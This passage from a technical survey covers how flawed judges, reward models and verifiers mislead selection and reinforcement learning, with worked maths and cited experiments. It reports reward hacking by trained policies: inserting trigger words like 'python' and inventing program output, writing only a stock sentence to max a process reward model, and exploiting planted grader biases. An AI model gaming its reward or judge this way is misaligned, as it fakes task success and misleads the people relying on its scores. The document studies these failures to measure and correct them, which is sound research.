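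Training can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears. Egashira and colleagues gave one model a verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model never wrote the word, and it trained much as it would have with a correct verifier.

This protection depends on the generator, so it can disappear when someone changes the model or the prompt. The search algorithm that Kwa and colleagues used easily produced the string. A person who writes their own answer can also paste in any text that the judge scores highly. If a judge will score text from strangers, it is therefore a weak defence that our own model never writes such text.

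### When random error is dangerous

Normal noise only slows selection down, but other kinds of random error can make the result worse as the number of candidates grows, even when the error has nothing to do with the text. For example, a judge might be perfect except that a software fault gives a random 1% of answers the maximum score. With 10 candidates, the winner's average quality is 1.39. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the faulty score, and the average falls to 0.92. With 1,000, a fault is almost certain, so the winner is effectively a random answer, with an average quality of about zero.

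Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose the error is independent of quality, has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and produces extreme values much more often than quality does. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[Q \mid Q+Z \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[Q]$$

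A very high score needs either very high quality or a very large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is one enormous error, so answers with extreme scores are no better on average than answers picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the errors are normally distributed, a very high score most likely reflects a mix of high quality and error, so it is still evidence of quality. They also prove that if the errors' tails shrink faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the score.

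Gui and colleagues analyse the case where quality does have an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the quality of the selected answer approaches that limit as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off somewhere above the average, and with heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality rose and then fell under all the heaviest-tailed errors. Under one much milder heavy-tailed error it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall, so a test with a few hundred candidates can't rule out a decline at a few thousand.

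Independent error can make selection useless, but not worse than a random pick. If the errors stay fixed, raising an answer's quality can't lower its chance of winning. Better answers are therefore at least as likely to win as worse ones, and the average winner is at least as good as the average answer. A judge can do worse than chance, as the one with the harmful trait does, only if its errors are related to quality.

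El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error determines which one applies. Their setting assumes that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If quality and error are jointly normal with an average of zero, variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, then for a high threshold $t$

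$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S>t] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,t$$

This is negative only if $c$ is below $-a$, which requires errors that vary more than quality and are strongly negatively correlated with it. For example, with $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the best of 100 has an average quality of −0.89. Such a judge would be easy to detect, because its scores would be negatively correlated with quality. In the example with the harmful trait, the best of 100 is worse than chance even though the correlation is +0.55, because the trait's errors are rare and large instead of normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest on the worst answers, where selection drives quality down to its minimum.

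### Errors with no lean at all

Error can depend on quality even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, answers with a quality between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a variance of 4, and all other answers are scored exactly. The highest scores then go to middling answers that happened to get large positive noise. An answer with a true quality of 2.5 scores 2.5 and loses to a mediocre one that happened to score 5. By a rough calculation, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average quality of about 0.3.

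According to the paper, average quality in this example approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. A direct calculation gives 1 instead, because the better answers within the noisy range need a slightly smaller upward error to reach any given score. In either case, average quality stays bounded however strong the selection, whereas with independent normal noise it would keep rising.

Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors of this kind, extreme selection favours the answers whose errors vary most. If a judge's errors vary most on bad answers, the highest scores eventually go to bad answers. In their simulations, this made the selected answers worse than a random pick, even though the judge ranked up to 83% of pairs correctly in the cases that failed.

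The same can happen with a trait that has no connection to quality. Suppose 5% of answers contain typos, which leave the judge's average score unchanged but add normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. When the judge picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, one with typos wins 66% of the time, and the winner's average quality is 1.19. That is slightly worse than when a judge always adds 3 points for a harmless trait. A researcher who compared the average scores of answers with and without typos would find no directional shift.

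### Evidence from real reward models

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they selected answers more strongly with the smaller models, by best-of-n or by training, the large model's score for the selected answers first rose and then fell. They point out that independent normal noise can't cause such a fall. They think the main cause is that selection finds answers unlike those the smaller models learned from, where the link between score and quality is weaker.

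Heavy-tailed error is another possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues tested it by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked light-tailed in most tests, including the one with realistic text, and the errors probably are too. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the fall came from a dependence between error and quality. The evidence is indirect because they studied different reward models from those Gao and colleagues used and couldn't search every possible text for extreme scores.

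Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true standard for the others. Under best-of-n, some pairs behaved roughly as independent normal noise predicts, with almost no fall in true quality. For other pairs with similar accuracy, true quality clearly declined. Independent noise therefore describes some judges reasonably well, but those judges can't be identified by accuracy alone.

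Moderate selection seems rarely to give worse answers than no selection. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The other six all involved a set of Python programming problems. With three of the reward models, choosing among more programs made the result steadily worse. Starling-7B's choice from 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a random pick. The study doesn't establish which features of the programs caused the reward models' errors.

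Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the judge's error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider harmful over-optimization a plausible default and call for a limit on how strongly developers optimize such systems.

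Their argument is strongest for open-ended goals. For maths and programming, researchers can check the answers and measure how quality changes with the score, as Gui and colleagues did. But even there, an upward trend measured with up to 32 candidates may not continue with more. Concluding that harm is the likely default because we can't locate the breaking point also requires evidence about how real errors behave, and that evidence is mixed so far.

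### What a shift under edits can warn about

An edit that moves a judge's average score reveals a feature of the text that the judge responds to. Selection can exploit that feature only if the generator can produce it and competing answers differ in it. A directional shift is therefore not enough to cause harm. For example, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which answer is selected.

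Selection can also go wrong when a judge's average shift is zero. If a judge raises the scores of short answers and lowers those of long ones by the same amount, the average doesn't move, but a generator can easily learn to write short answers. The judge that became erratic with typos also has an average shift of zero, and it selects badly after a single round.

A penalty for typos matters little when a chatbot's answers compete with one another, because language models rarely misspell words. It matters much more when pupils write the answers. Markdown is a greater concern for chatbots, because the same model can write with or without it, and four of the five graders in Soumik's experiment strongly preferred it. The note about careful revision, worth 0.78 points to Llama-3.1-8B, is also a greater concern, because any language model can add it to every answer.

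A shift matters more when the competing answers are closer in quality. A bonus of 0.78 points will rarely make a poor answer win if the candidates' scores typically differ by three points, but it will determine the winner in most cases if they differ by half a point. Strong models often produce 100 answers of similar quality, so even a small preference for a trait could determine which one wins.

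## What happens when models are trained on flawed judges

Best-of-n chooses among answers that a model has already written, whereas training changes the model, so the next batch of answers contains more of whatever scored well in the last one. A training run may repeat this hundreds of times. By the selection argument, the model should learn to produce more of any feature that the judge overrates, while random errors should mostly cancel out. Experiments have supported both predictions in some settings. In others, random errors ruined training, or errors that depended on the text did no measurable harm.

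### Why random error should only slow learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with a verifier that marks answers 1 or 0 and makes random errors. Such a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability FPR and rejects a right one with probability FNR. If $r^*$ is the correct mark and $r$ is the verifier's mark, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR})\,r^*$$

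The first term is the same for every answer, right or wrong. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the earlier example with eight maths answers, subtracts the group's average from each mark, which removes this constant. If a fraction $a$ of the answers in a group are right, the expected average is $\text{FPR} + Ja$, where $J = 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$. The subtraction leaves

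$$J(r^* - a)$$

A perfect verifier would give $r^* - a$. As long as $J$ is positive, random error therefore changes the size of the average push but not its direction. Suppose three of the eight answers are right, the false positive rate is 20% and the false negative rate is 10%, so $J$ is 0.7. The expected distance from the group's average then shrinks from 0.625 to 0.44 for right answers and from 0.375 to 0.26 for wrong ones.

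GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the marks, $\sigma$, which noise also changes. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the gap between right and wrong answers after this division is $J/\sigma$. When three in eight answers are right, the gap with the noisy verifier is 68% of the gap with a perfect one, close to the 70% that $J$ alone predicts. When only 2% are right, it is about 24%, because false positives far outnumber right answers and account for most of the spread in the marks. The same verifier can therefore slow learning much more on hard problems than on moderate ones.

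In this theory, the long-run outcome depends on the sign of $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index. If $J$ is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, and Rad and colleagues describe the noise as affecting only how fast it gets there. If $J$ is zero, the marks contain no information and accuracy only drifts. If $J$ is negative, the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and accuracy falls towards zero.

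They estimate that a verifier with a $J$ of 0.5 requires roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one. This is reasonable for the middle of training, but their equation implies much longer delays near the end. If both error rates are 25%, reducing the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. A developer who stops both runs after the same number of steps could easily see lower final accuracy with the noisy verifier.

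Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while flipping marks at random. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. The type of error also mattered, even at the same $J$. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey includes this work, report that the model scored 20.8 with clean marks. With a $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. This fits the calculation for hard problems, where false positives slow learning more.

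### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the best-known example of tolerance. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the marks for a random share of them, giving right answers 0 and wrong ones 1. Before training, the model scored about 5% on the 500 maths problems in MATH-500. Its score peaked at 75.85% with no marks reversed and reached 72.02% with 40% reversed. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

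This is better than the theory predicts, since $J$ is only 0.2 when 40% of the marks are reversed. Lv and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer often contains useful reasoning, so rewarding it still helps. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead gave the model 0.025 points for each of up to 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check", with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its solutions until it ran out of space to give a final answer.

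The phrase experiment also weakens the case for tolerance. If a reward that never checks the answer can lift the model to 70%, most of the rise to 72% under reversed marks might have needed very little information about which answers were right. The model may have been learning to use skills it already had.

The model may also have been trained on the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In another study they review, random rewards raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods using noisy or random rewards did not transfer to Llama and OLMo models. This is a serious problem for the field because 44 of the 46 studies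 in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of reversed marks in Lv and colleagues' experiments. With 30% of the marks reversed, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts slower learning, not collapse. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning and conclude that tolerance holds mainly for models that already reason well.

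Random error can also lower final accuracy without causing a collapse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The study trained for a fixed time and penalised the policy for moving away from a reference model. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that accuracy settles at a level that depends on $J$, so longer training may not recover the loss. The study also left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about six points.

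Researchers disagree about whether flipping all the marks for a question does more harm than flipping the marks of individual answers. Lv and colleagues expected individual flips to do little harm beyond slowing training. But Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that individual flips did more harm, in experiments that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Flipping all the marks for a question up to 15% of the time left the best score within two points of a clean run, whereas flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The two teams used different tasks and algorithms, so neither result settles the question.

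Lv and colleagues also tested real reward models, whose errors aren't random. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that picked the better of two responses 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. When GPT-4o compared the resulting policies, the one trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% model by a net 25%. The least accurate reward model's scores were also closer together, so accuracy may not be the only reason for the gap.

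### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors on a task where they could check every answer: adding and subtracting several decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect verifier and introduced one kind of error at a time. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At each step, the model answered 64 new questions four times each.

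They distinguish three outcomes besides normal training. In a delay, accuracy lags behind normal training but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then stops well short of that level. In a collapse, it falls. The table shows the share of 500 new questions answered correctly after training.

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
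| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers classify the random errors as delays. This is accurate for Qwen, but OLMo, trained with a verifier that rejected a random half of its right answers, was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training. More training might or might not have closed the gap.

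The systematic false negative did less damage to OLMo than the random one. When the verifier rejected right answers that used the formula bracket, the model learned to write its formulas another way and then trained almost normally. A policy can't avoid random rejections by changing how it writes. Errors that depend on the text are therefore not always more harmful than random ones, since the policy may be able to avoid those that reject right answers.

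A policy has no such incentive to avoid false positives. When the verifier was set to accept answers within 10% of the true value, it was accepting nearly every answer after about 50 steps. Once every answer in a group gets a 1, none is above or below average and learning stops. At that point the false positive rate has risen to 1 and $J$ has fallen to zero, which measuring $J$ before training would not have revealed.

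Some false positives were too hard to trigger. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most cases, the false positive rate stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training. It did more damage when the range was near 300 tokens, the length that answers reach in normal training.

### Why "python" was worse than "Certainly"

The two keywords give the same unearned reward but encourage different behaviour. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then usually worked through the sum as before. With "python", instead of doing the arithmetic, it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run the program. Both habits spread because they always received a reward of 1.

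The simple theory doesn't predict this collapse. The verifier never rejects a right answer, so $J$ can't be negative and accuracy shouldn't fall. A likely explanation is that the model commits to a style before working out the answer. At the start of training, ordinary answers were right only about a fifth of the time, while answers with a program always passed. Training therefore favours writing programs, even though a right ordinary answer earns the same reward as a wrong answer with a program. Rad and colleagues' model treats each way of solving a problem as always right or always wrong, so it leaves out this competition between styles.

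To predict which triggers are harmful, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_k}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers that contain the trigger, and $A_1$ to $A_k$ are the advantages those answers would get from a perfect verifier. In the earlier group of eight, the three right answers had an advantage of +1.29 and the five wrong ones had −0.77. The conditional advantage is therefore +0.26 if the trigger appears in two right answers and two wrong ones, and −0.77 if it appears only in wrong answers. The sign shows whether answers with the trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest.

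The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
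| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse. For example, "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, and the model learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative advantage tended to disappear because good answers seldom contained them. Phrases with a positive advantage spread along with good answers and led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. An association with good answers prevents a collapse, but it can also help an error spread.

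The trigger also has to work reliably to make training collapse. When the verifier accepted only 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended at a mediocre level. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger and training was nearly normal, possibly because a trigger that works half the time stops being useful once the model gets most of its answers right without it.

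### A tolerance on one side of the truth

The verifier that accepted near misses had a symmetric tolerance, allowing answers to be too high or too low by the same proportion. Egashira and colleagues also tested a one-sided tolerance, which accepted near misses only above the true value or only below it. This verifier accepted only some of the wrong answers that the symmetric one did, and its false positive rate was lower at the start. Yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. It could collapse with a one-sided tolerance, whereas it plateaued with the symmetric one.

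The researchers suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushes a model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose, for example, that the true value is 100 and a model's answers scatter around some centre with a standard deviation of 4. A verifier that accepts anything from 90 to 110 passes 98.8% of the answers when the centre is 100, and fewer if the centre moves in either direction. A verifier that accepts only 100 to 110 passes 49.4% of the answers centred on 100 but 78.9% of those centred on 105, so it rewards the model for overestimating.

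This is a simplification, because a language model writes digits and its errors may not form a bell curve around the true value. Egashira and colleagues inferred the push from the worse results. Comparing how many final answers were too high with how many were too low would test it directly.

The one-sided verifier does more damage than the symmetric one, even though it makes fewer errors, because its errors favour one kind of wrong answer over its mirror image. Both verifiers accept some wrong answers and never reject right ones, so the symmetric verifier, which makes more errors, causes the larger shift in the share of answers accepted. A researcher would have to look at which wrong answers pass to discover why the one-sided verifier does more damage.

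A symmetric tolerance isn't always safe either. When the researchers started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, training collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.01%. They suspect this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding near misses provided no training signal for improvement.

The main results held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But all these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had designed. Real judges have many faults at once, and most are less consistent than a keyword that always works.

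### Small shifts before training, large ones after

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They first had GPT-4o edit written maths solutions without changing their meaning, by rephrasing them, making them wordier, making them more concise, or reordering the text within a step. They then scored the solutions with two 7-billion-parameter models, one from Skywork and one from Qwen. Each of the four kinds of edit lowered the average score from both models, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the edits caused a directional shift, but a very small one.

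The checking process may have made the models look slightly steadier than they are. GPT-4o tested every pair for equivalence, but people reviewed only the pairs whose scores had changed by more than 0.5, and removed any they found flawed. Equally flawed pairs with smaller score changes were more likely to stay in.

The researchers then used process reward models to train a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on hard problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the judge, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen judge's score for a solution is the lowest score given to any of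 its steps, and a solution without mathematics has no wrong step to lower that score.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of the gain under the Skywork judge came from style by rephrasing the trained policy's solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, but rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain, and the researchers attribute it to stylistic shortcuts.

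The researchers tested the small edits on the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model but the trained policy's solutions on the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the results don't show that training made a judge more sensitive to rephrasing. The smaller model might have reacted strongly to rephrasing even before training. The two models behaved very differently in another experiment, where the researchers searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the smaller model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the larger one's only from 0.320 to 0.377.

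The finding that 43% of the gain disappeared assumes that rephrasing doesn't change the scores of solutions from the untrained policy. A control could have tested this, but Tiwari and colleagues report no scores for rephrased versions of those solutions. If rephrasing had lowered their scores by 0.02, as it did on average for the larger model, the share of the gain that disappeared would be 38%. If it had lowered them by 0.1, the share would be about 17%.

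The researchers call the 57% of the gain that survived rephrasing the content component, but better mathematics can't explain much of it, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy may have learned to include steps that look sophisticated in any wording. The overall failure is therefore clear, but how it divides into style and content is less so. The Qwen result also shows that neither of the other tests is a reliable safety check. Edits hardly changed that judge's scores, and the best 100-token string lowered its average score on new problems, yet the policy almost immediately found a way to get full marks from it.

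### When false positives do little harm

Tests for computer programs often miss mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training using MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks with about three tests each. One group of runs used these original tests as the verifier, and the other used a separate collection of about 105 tests per task. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for the same number of steps.

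The original tests were lenient, and about 15% of the untrained model's programs that passed them failed the larger collection. The runs with the original tests also earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. But on tasks that neither group had trained on, they ended only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Zhang had decided before the experiment to accept a gap of less than 1.5 points, and the result met that standard.

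These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. But the policy showed little sign of learning to exploit them. False positives made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Untrained models wrote most of the same kinds of wrong program. On the task with the largest persistent group of confirmed mistakes, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy hadn't converged on a single exploit.

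A probable reason is that each weakness was specific to one task. A program that slips past the tests for sorting a list won't pass the tests for finding a prime number, whereas the word "Certainly" works on every maths problem. The comparison within groups also limits the damage, because a right program and a wrong one that both pass get the same reward, and GRPO doesn't favour either. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, however, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only programs that had failed the larger collection of tests.

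Zhang examined all 2,821 of these false positives and confirmed that 48% were wrong programs. In many other cases, the larger collection had wrongly rejected a good program or used inputs that the task didn't allow. The real error rate of the original tests was therefore lower than it first appeared, which may partly explain the small effect.

The share of false positives also did not grow in two other small models, including in runs of 800 steps. The evidence from the longer runs is fairly strong for DeepSeek-Coder but weak for Llama, where the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise. All three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. The result may not hold for stronger models, because a larger model might recognise that a task has only a few tests and write programs to match them.

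### Biases planted in LLM graders

Keywords and program tests are much simpler than the preferences of an LLM grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 study in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in graders that score responses against a rubric, then used those graders to train policies. The policies exploited six of the eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. They took longer to find biases less related to the task, and never exploited two of those.

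A run stopped after 60 steps would have ended before any policy began to exploit a bias. But the delay probably depends on the policy, the learning rate and how often the rewarded behaviour occurs at the start, so 68 steps isn't a safe limit for other projects. The policies didn't exploit two of the biases, which is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a policy has to produce a behaviour before training can reinforce it, though they might have done so in a longer run.

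LLM graders can also accept trivial or empty responses as correct, and some policies trained with such graders have ended up writing little else.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies they surveyed that the harm depends less on how often a verifier makes mistakes than on whether the policy can find and repeat them. The experiments on keywords and leaky tests fit this conclusion well. But error rates still matter. In one study they cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The survey compares the direction of results and not their size, because the studies used such different models, tasks and training times.

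A judge's error rate can also change as the policy learns. In another study in the survey, a weak LLM grader marked medical responses against a rubric. As training went on, the grader credited the policy's responses with meeting more criteria, and the share of these newly credited criteria that the responses didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, this share didn't rise. But when other judges compared the responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Those judges may also be biased, but the result suggests that the rubric rewarded the wrong things, which a more accurate grader could not have fixed.

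## Which remedies remove a lean and which only reduce scatter

An edit's effect on a judge's scores has three parts: a mean shift over all answers, shifts that recur on particular answers, and run-to-run noise. Most remedies act on only some of these parts.

| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| More answers | Chance variation in the average | The mean shift |
| More runs of one judge | Run-to-run noise | The mean shift and item-specific shifts |
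| More judges | Noise, and shifts that the judges don't share | Shifts that they share |
| Statistical correction | The error in a reported total | The individual verdicts |
| Cleaning the text | Shifts caused by whatever the cleaner removes | Reactions to everything else |
| Debiasing prompts, retraining, reweighting | Mean and item-specific shifts | Run-to-run noise |
| A trusted verifier on some training steps | Harm to the policy | The faulty judge |

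### Averaging runs and judges

One easy remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 answer pairs. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5%, and a majority of five 48.2%. The judge mostly repeated its mistakes, and for the Qwen3 models, errors in different runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97.

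Suppose $k$ judges all have the same mean shift $\mu$. Their remaining errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their scores still has a mean shift of $\mu$, and its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,[1+(k-1)\rho]$$

That is the variance we would get from this number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

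With a correlation of $\rho = 0.944$, five runs are worth 1.05 independent judges. However many judges we add, this effective number, $k_{\text{eff}}$, can't exceed $1/\rho$. The mean shift doesn't depend on the number of judges $k$, so adding more leaves it unchanged, even if they are independent.

Using different models helps only slightly more than repeating one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges like them would never raise that number above about 2.6.

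The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Those comparisons favour the single judge because Kohli identified the best one from the same results. The best model differed between datasets, so someone choosing a judge in advance might have picked a worse one.

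All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes were answers of "contradiction", a label that was correct for only 16.5% of the items. The panel therefore had a common lean, which voting can't remove. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

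More accurate judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which gave them an effective number of only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five small open models were less correlated. Adding these models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A high effective number is therefore not a good enough reason to add weak judges.

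Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, vote on samples of 100 response pairs. For one category of pairs, a test that treated each sample's 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

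A learned combination of judges' scores can remove some leans that a plain average keeps. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a small model to predict preference ratings from the scores of ten judges with different rubrics. It explained about 58% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 50% for the average score. When the researchers skewed judges' scores upward, downward or toward the middle, the plain average lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned combinations stayed fairly stable. However, language models playing 14 characters, rather than people, supplied the preference ratings, and the simulated biases never changed the order of a judge's scores. The learned combinations also got much worse when the training ratings were biased.

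These experiments used fixed sets of answers, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of correlation-aware voting inside reinforcement learning. For reward models, Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. We would expect this from the formula, because a policy can still exploit any error that the judges share.

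### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Suppose 10% of the posts on a forum are abusive. A judge catches 95% of the abusive posts, a share known as its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will flag

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 11.3\%$$

of all posts. Now suppose typos raise the false positive rate to 8% and leave the sensitivity alone. The judge then flags

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.08 = 16.7\%$$

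Abuse seems to have risen by almost half, though only the spelling has changed. With 100,000 posts, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is about 16.5% to 16.9%. A million posts would narrow the interval but not correct the error.

If we know the judge's error rates, we can work backwards from the share it flags, $m$, to the true share, $p$:

$$p = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{FPR}}$$

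This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, which also determines how fast a policy learns from a verifier with random errors. For the noisy posts, the formula gives (16.7 − 8)/(95 − 8), or 10%, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires a nonzero $J$, because a judge with $J = 0$ flags abusive and harmless posts equally often.

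*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a threshold instead of an estimate. To show that less than 10% of its posts are abusive, a platform needs the judge to flag less than 11.3% of clean posts or less than 16.7% of noisy ones.

Researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which consists of posts that people have also labelled. If that set contains only clean posts, they will use a false positive rate of 2% for the noisy posts too and get (16.7 − 2)/(95 − 2), or 15.8%. This correction removes less than one of the 6.7 excess percentage points.

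Correcting with the wrong error rates can make comparisons worse. Suppose 10% of posts are abusive on each of two forums, one with clean posts and one with noisy posts. The raw figures differ by 5.4 points, although the true difference is zero. Correcting both with the clean error rates increases the difference to 5.8 points, because the formula divides it by a $J$ of 0.93. If $J$ were 0.5, the correction would double the difference.

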